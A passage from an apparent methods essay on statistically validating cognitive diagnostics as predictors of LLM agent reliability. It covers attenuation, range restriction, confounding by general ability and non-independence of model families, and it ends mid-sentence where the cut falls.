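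Even a huge difference between two correlations can be weak evidence in a small sample. In an example from Meng and colleagues, observers watched films of 15 psychologists running an experiment and rated their professional manner and friendliness. Professional manner correlated .63 with how closely the psychologists' results matched what they had been led to expect, and friendliness correlated −.03. The difference between these correlations gives Z = 1.68, which is significant only in a one-sided test. Hou and colleagues compared tracking with arithmetic as predictors across 18 models, and their interval was also too wide to show which predicts better.

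Using several controls can help. Meng and colleagues extend the test to planned contrasts, which compare one predictor with the average of several others. When they compared friendliness with three other traits together, Z rose to 2.34. A study of state tracking could similarly compare the probe with the average of its arithmetic, copying and cancellation controls, as long as the researcher chooses the contrast in advance. Meng and colleagues also warn that their approximation is less dependable when correlations reach .80, which they call rare in psychology. Such correlations are common between tests of language models, so a study should use the full variance formula in their appendix or resample the models.

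Meng and colleagues suggest that if two tests have similar correlations and don't differ significantly, a practitioner may use the shorter one. With a panel of 20 models, following this rule would nearly always mean choosing the shorter test, because the study could hardly detect a difference. To show that the two tests predict equally well, a study must produce an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that would matter.

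### What noise does to the correlation

The calculations so far concern the correlation between the scores as measured, and noise makes this lower than the correlation between the true values. To see by how much, write each measured score as a true value plus an error unrelated to anything else. The errors then add nothing to the covariance between diagnostic and criterion, but they do add to the variance of each. If a measure's repeatability is R, its measured variance is the true variance divided by R. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, so

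observed r = true r × √(R₁ × R₂).

This effect is called attenuation. With a true correlation of .50 and repeatabilities of .70 for the diagnostic and .60 for the criterion, the observed correlation is .50 × √.42 = .32. The number of models needed for 80% power rises from 29 to about 73.

Using k times as many items or runs raises the repeatability from R to kR / [1 + (k − 1)R], provided that the errors average out.

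| Measurement | Repeatability of diagnostic | Repeatability of criterion | Observed r | Models for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | .70 | .60 | .32 | 73 |
| 14 times as many diagnostic items | .97 | .60 | .38 | 52 |
| Four times as much of both | .90 | .86 | .44 | 39 |
| No noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | .50 | 29 |

The improvement in the second row is usually the cheapest. Hou and colleagues' main set of 840 items cost about four dollars in fees for all eight commercial models together, plus an hour and a half of computing for the ten local ones. Repeating an agent benchmark can cost hundreds of times as much, and it removes only the noise between runs, not the effect of which tasks happened to be chosen on a model's score.

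The last row also shows the limit of this remedy. Even with perfect measurement, an observed correlation of .50 across 20 models has an interval from .07 to .77, because a different sample of 20 models would have given a different correlation.

Dividing the observed correlation by √(R₁ × R₂) gives an estimate of the true correlation but doesn't make it more certain. An observed correlation of .32 in 20 models has an interval from −.14 to .67. Dividing both ends by .65 gives −.21 to 1.03, which includes impossible values. A study should report the uncorrected correlation first, since anyone who uses the diagnostic will work with noisy scores.

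Unequal noise can also create a false difference between a diagnostic and its control. If both have a true correlation of .50 with a perfectly measured criterion, but their repeatabilities are .90 and .50, the observed correlations will be .47 and .35. The diagnostic then appears to capture something the control does not, but only because it has more items or fewer scores at the extremes.

### Very weak models and frontier-only panels

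The spread of the models also changes the correlation. Suppose that reliability rises along a straight line with the diagnostic score, with the same scatter everywhere. If r is the correlation in one panel and a second panel's scores have u times the spread, the correlation in the second is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

A diagnostic might correlate .50 with reliability across a panel of models. Adding very weak and very strong models until the spread of diagnostic scores doubles would raise the correlation to .76, which about 12 models would be enough to detect. Restricting the original panel to strong models so that the spread halves would lower the correlation to .28, which would take about 100 models to detect. In all three panels, one more point on the diagnostic goes with the same gain in reliability.

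Princeton's leaderboard of 15 agents shows how much a correlation can depend on which agents are included. Across the full leaderboard, where accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80%, accuracy and overall reliability correlate at .92. Among the six agents above 65%, the correlation is only .34, computed from Princeton's rounded scores. Adding the next agent, at 62.2%, raises it to .72. With only six or seven agents, neither figure is strong evidence on its own, and a single model near the edge of the range can make the relation look weak or strong.

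Both kinds of panel are acceptable, but it is a mistake to establish a correlation across a wide range of models and then rely on it to choose among the best ones. This is tempting because weak models are cheap to run and including them makes statistical significance easier to reach.

A researcher can avoid much of the confusion by reporting the slope as well as the correlation, for example that ten more points on the diagnostic go with four more points of reliability. If the relation is linear, choosing models by their diagnostic scores changes the correlation but not the expected slope, although the slope estimate is less certain when the models have a narrow range of scores. The study should also report its prediction error, in points of reliability, for the models a user might choose between.

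### How many models researchers have tested

Public leaderboards list many more agents than models. For *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) collected results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on tasks in a computer terminal, and from seven benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). In these data, an "agent" is a model in a particular harness, sometimes with a particular setting for how much it reasons.

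| Evaluation | Models or agents | Tasks | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 101 agents in 23 harnesses | 89 | 5 |
| Seven HAL benchmarks | 13 to 38 agents per benchmark, in two harnesses | 45 to 307 | Usually 1 |
| Rabanser and colleagues | 15 models | 191 | 5 |
| Khanal and colleagues | 10 models | 396 | 3 in each of two harnesses |

A sample of 101 different models would be enough to detect a correlation of .30, but some of the 101 agents on Terminal-Bench are built on the same model. A model has the same diagnostic score in every harness, so five agents built on one model show how much the harness matters but provide only one diagnostic score.

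Earlier results are hard to combine as well. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks and found that only two of the benchmarks had earlier evaluations of at least four of those models in the same harness. CogBattery tested 54 models, so a larger panel is possible for short tests. Many available models also share training, so the effective number of models is smaller than the count.

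Cost is mainly an obstacle for expensive models. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs. According to Ndzomga, running one agent once through all the HAL benchmarks in that study costs a median of about $800. On GAIA, the median is $140 for one pass, or 85 cents per task, but the most expensive agent cost $2,829.

At GAIA's median price, the criterion proposed earlier, with 100 tasks and eight runs of each, would cost about 680 dollars per model.

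| Aim | Models | Runs | Cost at the median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect r = .50 without noise | 29 | 23,200 | $20,000 |
| Detect the same correlation with the noise above | 73 | 58,400 | $50,000 |
| Tell .60 from .50 | 310 | 248,000 | $211,000 |

A well-funded laboratory could pay for the last row but would struggle to find 310 suitable models. A panel of frontier models would cost much more per model. At the highest price on GAIA, about 17 dollars per task, eight runs of 100 tasks would cost nearly 14,000 dollars for one model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that repeating the whole HAL evaluation eight times would cost about 320,000 dollars. The article also reports that HAL has paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability, and it recommends that evaluators publish their results in a shared format. With shared records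 of individual runs, a researcher could reuse agent runs that others have paid for and add only the diagnostic scores, if the harness and conditions match.

Ndzomga proposes another way to reduce the number of runs, which is to test new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserves the ranking by average success. The method is riskier when the criterion is success on every run. A pass rate of 50% may mean that half the agents always solve the task or that every agent solves it half the time. In the first case the task is very informative. In the second, hardly any agent would succeed eight times in a row, so the task can't separate the agents. A study of repeatability should select its tasks using repeated runs by models outside the panel.

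### Task-level data from a few models

Khanal and colleagues have only ten models but more than 23,000 runs, so an analysis of single runs may look like a way around the shortage of models. The usual tool is a multilevel model, a regression that allows for the fact that runs by the same language model, or on the same task, resemble one another. For a study of state tracking it could have the form

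log-odds of success = a + b × score + c × changes + d × (score × changes) + model effect + task effect + model's own response to changes

where "score" is the language model's diagnostic score and "changes" is how often the state changes during the task. The last three terms vary at random from model to model or task to task.

The coefficient b is the relation between diagnostic score and success when the state doesn't change, and estimating it takes as many models as an ordinary correlation does. A model has the same diagnostic score in all of its runs, so its thousandth run gives no new information on what happens at a different score. Suppose that lasting differences between models account for 5% of the variance in results. Ten models with about 2,340 runs each are then worth only

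23,392 / [1 + 2,339 × .05] ≈ 198 independent runs

for estimating b, and no amount of further running could raise this above 10 / .05 = 200. An analysis that leaves out the model effect treats all 23,392 runs as independent and will report a far smaller standard error than the data justify. Giving each model its own fixed intercept doesn't help, because the intercepts absorb every difference between models and leave nothing for the diagnostic score to explain.

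A study can estimate the coefficient c from few models, because each model attempts tasks with both few and many state changes and can be compared with itself. Suppose the success rates of ten models are on average 15 percentage points lower when the state changes many times, and the drop has a standard deviation of 10 points across models. The standard error is 10/√10 = 3.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 22 points. Ten models are therefore enough to show that frequent changes make agents less reliable, if the tasks are otherwise alike. This supports the claim that tracking matters in agent work, but it does not show that a diagnostic can identify which models track state poorly.

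That claim depends on d, which measures whether success drops more for models with low diagnostic scores when the state changes often. Testing d is more specific than correlating the scores with reliability, because a model that is worse at everything doesn't necessarily lose more from state changes. Still, each model provides only one data point, its drop in success paired with its score. Even if the drops were measured perfectly and correlated .60 with the scores in the expected direction, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation from ten models would run from −.05 to .89.

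## Separating the diagnosed capacity from general ability and scale

Larger and better-trained language models do better on nearly every test, so general ability alone could make a diagnostic correlate with agent reliability. To find out whether the diagnostic helps predict reliability beyond general ability, a researcher has to compare models of similar general ability, which requires a good measure of that ability.

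### How much different tests have in common

Factor analysis estimates how well a few unobserved quantities could explain the correlations among a set of tests. Haznitrama and colleagues applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The benchmarks' correlations with this factor, called loadings, ranged from .768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to .943 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The agent benchmarks Terminal-Bench and τ-bench also had high loadings, at .834 and .818.

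If two tests have only the general factor in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings on it. GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service, would then correlate .943 × .818 = .77. If n-back accuracy also correlated .77 with τ-bench, that would be weak evidence that rebooking flights requires working memory, just as the GPQA Diamond correlation is weak evidence that it requires graduate-level physics.

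Cognitive diagnostics seem to have less in common than these benchmarks do. Hou and colleagues summarised their 13 tasks with principal components, which are weighted sums of scores chosen to capture as much variance as possible. The first component accounted for 39.23% of the variance across their 54 models, so a typical task loads about √.39 = .63 on it. If this component measures the same ability as the benchmark factor, general ability alone would make a typical diagnostic correlate about .63 × .83 = .52 with Terminal-Bench.

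The first component correlated .797 with the logarithm of parameter count, and .839 within families that had more than one model in the panel, but size and general ability aren't interchangeable. The first correlation leaves over a third of the component's variance unexplained. When Hou and colleagues removed the variance that size predicted from every task, the first component still accounted for 27.00% of what remained, so models of the same size evidently differ in ways that affect many tasks at once.

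Earlier researchers found similar patterns. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. One component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and three for about 97%. They cite an analysis by Ilić in which one factor explained 85% of performance on two leaderboards, and one by Burnell and colleagues in which three factors explained 82% on another. These percentages depend on which tests and models the researchers chose, and they don't show why scores rise together. Ilić and Gignac (2024) ask in the subtitle of *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* whether the pattern indicates general intelligence or achievement.

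### The baseline a diagnostic has to beat

The baseline is a forecast made from ordinary benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues made such forecasts for two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They reduced scores on seven benchmarks to three components, fitted a curve to the weaker models and used it to predict the performance of the top 10%. The predictions for GPT-4 and Claude 2 were accurate, although both were far better agents than any model used to fit the curve. Such extrapolation is a demanding test, but each collection had only one or two held-out models.

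Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, used newer models and harder agent benchmarks. For each of four agent benchmarks (GAIA and three on software engineering), they selected 100 items from nearly 60,000 in 19 ordinary benchmarks. They forecast each model's score by selecting items that tracked agent performance in the other 13 models and fitting a regression to those 13. The forecasts missed by 3.80 percentage points on average, and the average Spearman correlation (Pearson's r computed on ranks) between forecasts and results was .81. Running the 100 items cost less than 1% as much as running the agent benchmark.

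The selected items often had little to do with the agent's work. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix bugs from text descriptions, yet 65 of the 100 items that Song and colleagues used to forecast it require understanding images. They explain that these items best separate the strongest models, while most of the models can already do the coding items. This example counts against their use of the selected items as evidence of which abilities each agent benchmark needs.

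In other studies, general benchmarks predict agent performance less well. *APTBench* (2025) reports weak and mostly negative correlations between five general benchmarks, including MMLU, and agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Strong models may score too similarly on older tests to be ranked by them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) predicts agent performance from a general index of model ability. Its predictions are well calibrated for multi-agent systems but systematically too high for single agents.

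All these forecasts concern average success. A diagnostic might add more when the criterion is success on every run, since accuracy correlated only .43 with outcome consistency on Princeton's leaderboard. Researchers would first have to establish how well general ability predicts their chosen reliability measure.

### Partial correlation and incremental validity

A partial correlation measures the relation between two variables after removing what a third predicts about each of them. For a diagnostic D, a criterion Y and a control C,

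partial r = (r_DY − r_DC × r_YC) / √[(1 − r_DC²)(1 − r_YC²)]

where r_DY is the correlation between diagnostic and criterion, and so on. One can get the same number by predicting D from C and Y from C with straight lines, then correlating the errors. A positive value means that models with better diagnostic scores than their general ability predicts also tend to be more reliable than it predicts.

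Researchers often express incremental validity as the additional share of variance explained by adding the diagnostic to a regression that already includes the control. If the control alone explains 40% of the variance in reliability and the two together explain 45%, the increment is five percentage points.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, warn that such an improvement in prediction can occur even when the construct being tested adds nothing. For example, adding a working-memory test to a reasoning benchmark can improve a forecast even if working memory contributes nothing beyond general ability, because both tests measure general ability imperfectly and together they measure it better than either does alone.

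### How an imperfect control creates a false increment

Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, so they correlate (r = .49 over 120 days). Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −.02. But controlling only for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a repeatability of .40, leaves a highly significant partial correlation of .33. The simulation gave a significant false result in 92% of 10,000 runs.

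The same thing can happen with language models. Suppose that a diagnostic, a measure of agent reliability and a control benchmark each correlate .80 with general ability and have nothing else in common. Any two of them then correlate .80 × .80 = .64, and the partial correlation between diagnostic and reliability is

(.64 − .64²) / (1 − .64²) = .39.

The true increment is zero, because the diagnostic would add nothing if the researcher could observe general ability directly. If the control correlates .95 with general ability, its correlation with each of the other measures is .76, and the false partial correlation falls to (.64 − .76²) / (1 − .76²) = .15.

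Testing more models makes the error worse. The table gives the approximate chance of finding a significant increment at the two-sided 5% level when none exists.

| Control's correlation with general ability | False partial correlation | 20 models | 50 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .80 | .39 | 38% | 80% | 98% |
| .95 | .15 | 9% | 17% | 31% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A larger panel estimates the partial correlation more precisely, but the estimate converges to .39 instead of zero. Westfall and Yarkoni found the same pattern across their simulated studies. False-positive rates were usually highest when the repeatability of the measures was between .3 and .7, because a study with much noisier measures can hardly detect anything, and with much better measures the control works.

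A benchmark can give highly repeatable scores and still be an inadequate control for general ability. GPQA Diamond depends on scientific knowledge as well as general ability, and repeated runs would measure that mixture more precisely without separating the two. Model size is also an imperfect control. In CogBattery it correlates about .80 with the first component, so a study that controlled only for size would roughly match the case in the table's first row. The partial taus from the March study of score tracking, which controlled for size and one other battery, could include a false increment for the same reason.

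### Better controls

The simplest improvement is to average several benchmarks. Suppose each correlates .80 with general ability and they have nothing else in common.

| Benchmarks in the average | Correlation with general ability | False partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .80 | .39 |
| 5 | .95 | .15 |
| 10 | .97 | .09 |
| 20 | .99 | .05 |

Combining benchmarks helps less if they also share something irrelevant, such as a question format. Ten multiple-choice knowledge tests would give a precise measure of a mix of knowledge and skill at multiple choice. A control index should therefore include varied tasks, such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. It should exclude agent tasks if the aim is to learn whether the diagnostic improves on predictions from ordinary benchmarks. The index in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* includes "agentic workflow tasks", although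 it is meant to measure ability independently of any agent mechanism. Controlling for such an index would remove some of the variation in agent reliability that the study is trying to predict.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate unobserved quantities and their relations together. For a study of working memory, one could write

benchmark score = a × G + specific part

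diagnostic score = b × G + c × W + specific part

agent reliability = p × G + q × W + error

where G is general ability and W is whatever several working-memory tests have in common beyond it. Each test has its own a, or its own b and c. The increment of interest is q, the relation between W and reliability among models with equal G. Estimating it requires several ordinary benchmarks and at least two, preferably more, diagnostics that actually share W. That may be the harder condition to meet, given that grouping tasks by psychological origin did not reliably improve predictions in CogBattery.

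It also takes many models. Westfall and Yarkoni describe the samples needed for adequate power as surprisingly large, and a panel of 20 or 30 agents would give a very uncertain q. A researcher could first estimate the benchmarks' loadings from public scores, without running any agents, as Haznitrama and colleagues did with 156 models. Loadings change with the range of ability, so the models used to estimate them should span about the same range as the agents.

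With a small panel, a sensitivity analysis may be more useful than a full model. Dividing the control's correlations by its assumed loading estimates what they would be with a perfect measure of general ability. In the example, .64/.80 = .80, and the corrected partial correlation is (.64 − .80²) / (1 − .80²) = 0. An assumed loading of .85 gives .17 instead, and .75 gives −.32. A study should report the corrected partial correlation for every plausible loading. If its sign changes within that range, the data can't show whether the diagnostic measures anything relevant to reliability beyond general ability.

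Researchers should also test predictions on held-out models. Song and colleagues show why in their comparison of PACE with the lasso, a form of regression that selects predictors by setting the weights of the others to zero. Errors are in percentage points.

| Agent benchmark | Lasso error, models used for fitting | Lasso error, held-out models | PACE error, held-out models | Lasso rank correlation, held out | PACE rank correlation, held out |
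|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 0.02 | 8.62 | 5.77 | .38 | .79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.00 | 2.82 | 2.09 | .15 | .67 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.00 | 3.53 | 2.23 | .60 | .89 |
| SWT-bench | 0.00 | 7.77 | 5.12 | .70 | .89 |

On GAIA, the lasso reproduced the scores of the 14 models almost perfectly because it had thousands of items to fit them with. Its error was more than 400 times larger for models it was not fitted to. A researcher who tries several diagnostics, scoring rules and subsets of items can overfit in the same way, though on a smaller scale.

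On SWE-bench Verified, the lasso's absolute error was only 2.82 points, although its forecasts barely matched the models' actual ranking (.15). The error is small mainly because the models have similar scores. A study should therefore also report the error from always predicting the average score of the other models.

Held-out testing guards against overfitting, but it doesn't remove the kind of false increment Westfall and Yarkoni describe. In the example with correlations of .80, the control alone explains 41% of the variance in reliability, and adding the diagnostic raises this to 50%. That gain would persist in new models because the diagnostic adds information about general ability, as would any other test that correlates .80 with general ability.

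The most informative comparison is between adding the diagnostic to the general index and adding a substitute, either the diagnostic's discriminant control or an ordinary benchmark of similar length and repeatability. If the diagnostic consistently reduces held-out error more than the substitute does, it probably measures something that matters for reliability and that the index misses.

### Which measure of scale to use

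Many studies control for size because it is easy to look up, but "size" can refer to several quantities. A mixture-of-experts model processes each token with only some of its groups of parameters, called experts. Qwen3 Coder 480B A35B, one of the models in the PACE study, has 480 billion parameters in total and 35 billion active ones, as its name indicates. It is larger than Falcon 180B when counted by total parameters but smaller than Llama-2 70B when counted by active ones. Hou and colleagues count the total. Total parameters more closely reflect how much a model can store, while active parameters more closely reflect how much calculation it does per token, so researchers should check both when a panel includes many such models.

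Neither number takes account of how long developers trained the model. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Llama-2 7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, comes to about 8.4 × 10²² operations. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens would have the same compute despite being ten times larger. For a mixture-of-experts model, N should be the active parameters, since only those take part in the calculation for each token.

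Ruan and colleagues found that within a model family, general ability rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which explains over 90% of the variance in ability. The relation is looser across families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. On tasks that small models fail and large ones solve, forecasts based on benchmark components were much more accurate than those based on compute. The Phi models looked unusually efficient, probably because the compute estimate leaves out what other models used to generate Phi's training data. Compute is therefore a better measure of scale than parameter count alone, but it is a poor substitute for measured ability.

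The computation a model does while answering can matter more than its size. In CogBattery, 32 models met a minimal standard on the 2-back task, but only three reached a balanced accuracy of .80 (the average of accuracy on matches and on non-matches). Those three had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in the panel, and were the only ones that reasoned in writing before answering. Controlling for parameter count would not have removed their advantage, and a researcher might have attributed it to unusually good working memory.

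Adding each model's token count to the regression as a control would be a mistake. An agent may use more tokens because it checks its work, which could be how it becomes reliable, or because it repeats steps without making progress. A better design is to give every model the same token budget and report results with and without written reasoning, so the researcher can see whether the diagnostic's relation to reliability holds in both conditions.

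Developers of many leading models disclose neither parameter counts nor training compute. Leaving those models out would exclude many of the agents people use, and relying on rumoured numbers would add an unknown error. The main analysis can use a benchmark index for every model, as Ruan and colleagues did for their agent predictions, and a secondary analysis can add size or compute for the models where these are public. Ruan and colleagues also translate ability into the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to match it. That figure can't replace the undisclosed compute, because it is derived from the benchmark scores and would only control for general ability a second time.

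### When the capacity is part of general ability

Controlling for general ability can also remove the effect a researcher wants to study. If keeping track of changing information helps models with mathematics, coding and long documents, it is one reason their benchmark scores rise together. Holding those scores constant then removes much of the variation in tracking, and the remaining correlation with reliability may be close to zero even though tracking is important for reliability.

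The bias can even change the sign. Suppose working memory and knowledge are unrelated, a benchmark index weights them equally, and reliability depends on working memory with a weight of .3 and on knowledge with a weight of .6. The correlation between working memory and reliability is .30. Working memory correlates .71 with the index, and reliability correlates .64 with it. The partial correlation is

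(.30 − .71 × .64) / √[(1 − .71²)(1 − .64²)] ≈ −.28.

Among models with the same index score, those with better working memory have less knowledge, and knowledge matters more for reliability. The analysis therefore makes working memory appear to reduce reliability, even though it improves it.

This objection is correct for causal claims, so a partial correlation near zero does not show that agents can do without the capacity. It matters less for forecasting claims, because a diagnostic that duplicates the benchmark scores adds little predictive information, even if the capacity helped produce those scores. A study should report the correlation with and without the control and state which claim each value is relevant to.

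Researchers can reduce the problem by building a second index from benchmarks that require little tracking, such as short factual questions, and excluding the diagnostic from both indices. If the diagnostic adds predictive power only when researchers control for this narrower index, the fuller index may have removed a real contribution of tracking, or the narrower one may have failed to capture general ability.

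If a diagnostic's correlation with reliability disappears after controlling for general ability, supporters can say that the capacity it measures is part of general ability. That argument alone doesn't justify the diagnostic, because supporters of a vocabulary test could say the same about vocabulary. Deciding between tracking and vocabulary requires an experiment that impairs tracking while leaving vocabulary intact.

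## Controlling for training lineage

Shared training can make a diagnostic correlate with agent reliability even after researchers control for general ability. Suppose a company trains its models heavily on both arithmetic and tool use. Its models may then do better on both a score-tracking diagnostic and agent tasks than their general ability predicts. In a panel with models from several companies, this would produce a correlation between the diagnostic and agent reliability even if agents didn't use score tracking.

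### How models come to be related

Besides sharing base weights, training text or recipes, models can learn from the outputs of the same teacher model. That link is hard to see from outside, but *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites work showing that a student model's outputs often contain identifiable traces of its teacher.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) looked for such dependence in 349 models that had answered the same 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement, and a shared base architecture added 7.6. Accurate models also agreed more with each other, even across developers. Agreement above chance does not prove shared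 training, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but the extra agreement between models with the same developer or architecture is harder to explain without it.

Models from different companies aren't fully independent either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between .74 and .82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

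If every model in a panel learned equally from the same web pages, this would raise or lower all their scores together and leave the validity coefficient, which is a correlation across models, unchanged. A false correlation can arise when only some of the models share an advantage.

### A correlation that exists in neither family

Biologists and anthropologists have long faced this problem. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented associations between marriage and descent customs across several hundred societies. Francis Galton asked how many of these societies were independent, since some might have inherited their customs from a common ancestor or borrowed them from neighbours. Anthropologists now call this lack of independence Galton's problem.

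Joseph Felsenstein made a similar point about species in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985). He imagined 40 species that form two groups of 20 close relatives. If the ancestors of the two groups happened to differ in two traits, such as body size and brain size, the 40 species would show a strong correlation between them. But the correlation would come from a single evolutionary split, so the species would not count as 40 independent pieces of evidence.

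Eight invented models show the same effect.

| Model | Family | Diagnostic score (%) | Agent reliability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 22 | 43 |
| A2 | A | 28 | 35 |
| A3 | A | 34 | 39 |
| A4 | A | 36 | 43 |
| B1 | B | 54 | 73 |
| B2 | B | 56 | 68 |
| B3 | B | 62 | 67 |
| B4 | B | 68 | 72 |

Across all eight models, r is .92 (p ≈ .001 if one treats them as independent), but within each family it is exactly zero. The data show only that family B is better than family A on both measures, and any other difference between the two families could explain that.

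In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) tested four measures of how similarly a model represents different languages, using 21 models from five families. They compared each measure with how well the models did in other languages after fine-tuning on English. The correlation was .84 for ANC, both before and after controlling for model size, and .90 for ILO.

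The researchers then shuffled the outcomes among the members of each family 10,000 times, which preserves the differences between families but breaks any relation within a family. The correlation was at least as high as the real one in 40% of the shuffles for ANC, but in only 1.4% for ILO. ANC's correlation therefore came mainly from differences between families, which controlling for size had not revealed. The test had limited power, so ANC could still have a weak relation within families.

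### How many independent models a panel contains

Economists estimate the loss of information from related cases with the Moulton factor. For families of equal size it is

1 + (m − 1) × ρx × ρe

where m is the number of models per family, ρx is the correlation between the diagnostic scores of models in the same family, and ρe is the correlation between their residuals. A residual is how far a model's reliability lies above or below the value that its diagnostic score predicts. Dividing the number of models by the factor gives the effective number.

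The two correlations multiply because the loss occurs only when both are present. If related models had unrelated diagnostic scores, a family's shared advantage in reliability would be spread evenly over high and low scorers and would not change the slope of the regression line. Each model would provide independent evidence about the line if the residuals of related models were unrelated, even if their diagnostic scores were similar.

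CogBattery's panel averages 54/23 = 2.35 models per family. With assumed correlations of .8 for the diagnostic and .5 for the residuals, the factor is

1 + 1.35 × .8 × .5 = 1.54

and the 54 models count as about 35. With these correlations, even a family with hundreds of models would count as no more than 2.5 independent ones, so a study gains more from adding families than from adding relatives.

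Unequal family sizes make the loss larger. The formula must then use the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the number of models, instead of the average m. If the 54 models consisted of families with 15, 10, 5 and 5 members and 19 models without relatives, the squared sizes would sum to 394, and 394/54 = 7.30. The factor would be 1 + 6.30 × .4 = 3.52, which leaves about 15 effective models.

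| Panel of 54 models | Effective number | 95% interval for an observed r of .50 |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 54 | .27 to .68 |
| 23 equal families | 35 | .20 to .71 |
| 23 very unequal families | 15 | −.02 to .81 |

Researchers have to estimate ρx and ρe from their own scores, because how closely related models resemble each other depends on the test. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports a correlation of .90 for one family of checkpoints on pooled scores but .556 on another composite. The factor corrects only the uncertainty. It treats a family's advantage as random noise, and it can't show whether the diagnosed capacity or something else about the family produced that advantage.

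### Resampling and leaving out families

A researcher can avoid assuming values for ρx and ρe by resampling whole families. The researcher draws families at random with replacement until there are as many as in the panel, keeps all the models in each family drawn, and computes the correlation. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the correlations gives the interval. For the eight invented models, half of the draws contain the same family twice and give r = 0, while the other half give r = .92. The interval therefore runs from 0 to .92, which is appropriately wide because two families provide almost no evidence.

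This method assumes that there are many independent families. Cameron and Miller (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that with few clusters, standard methods give confidence intervals that are too narrow and reject true null hypotheses too often. *GYROval* (2026) puts the usual minimum at about 50 clusters. Even CogBattery, with 23 families, has fewer than half that many. For panels of 11 to 20 models, with each model as its own cluster, *GYROval* gives false-positive rates of 8% to 12% for tests that should have 5%.

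*Beyond Completion* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the March version of the score-tracking study, resampled families in its panel of 20 models. The resulting interval for tau, .341 to .815, was almost the same as the one from resampling single models. The paper describes the panel as having 13 families, but its results table lists only nine, which is very few for this method. With the same assumed correlations as before, the 20 models would count as about ten independent ones.

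They also left out one family at a time, and tau stayed between .503 and .649, so no single family produced the result. The relation could still be absent within families, because differences among the remaining families can keep a correlation high. When Holmström and colleagues left out the weakest family in their panel, ANC's correlation was still .64.

Averaging each family into one point is stricter, but it leaves few points. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) reported a rank correlation of .893 between two measures of model behaviour across seven family averages, with an exact p-value of .012. After controlling for the models' initial accuracy, the correlation was still .767, but the p-value rose to .088. For the March panel, the published scores give a tau of .54 across nine family averages, not far below the .612 for all 20 models.

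Leaving out families also matters when researchers choose the test items. *M-GATE* (2026) built a grammar test from items that had tricked models on a panel. Meta's models scored .12 higher, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the test included only items chosen without using Meta's panel member, and the gain persisted when that member was excluded from the average. Researchers who adjust a diagnostic on models outside the study should therefore choose those models from families outside the study too.

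### Separating differences within and between families

A regression can estimate both relations at once:

reliability = a + b₁ × (score − family's mean score) + b₂ × family's mean score + family effect + error

Here b₁ is the slope of reliability on diagnostic score within families, and b₂ is the slope between families. In the invented data b₁ is 0 and b₂ is 1, so a family with a ten-point higher average score is ten points more reliable, but a higher score within a family does not predict higher reliability. A simpler regression with one slope and a random effect for each family would combine the two slopes into one estimate, because it assumes that a family's effect on reliability is unrelated to its diagnostic scores.

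Which coefficient matters depends on the decision. A developer choosing between companies could use a relation that exists only between families, if new families continue to follow it. Someone choosing between two models from the same company needs the within-family coefficient, b₁. A clearly positive b₁ also makes a claim about the capacity itself more convincing, since models in the same family share much of their training. Only families with at least two models help to estimate b₁, and these models usually differ in size.

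### Phylogenetic regression

Family labels treat all models within a family as equally close and models from different families as unrelated. Linguists have the same problem with languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that separate intercepts for language families capture only part of the dependence between languages, so researchers turn to methods based on a tree of descent. Biologists developed these methods because, as *Stochastic models in phylogenetic comparative methods* (2024) notes, ignoring shared history gives wrong confidence intervals and p-values.

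For language models, a researcher could start with a distance such as the one proposed by Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*. They give models short openings of text and compare how they continue. The similarity of two models is

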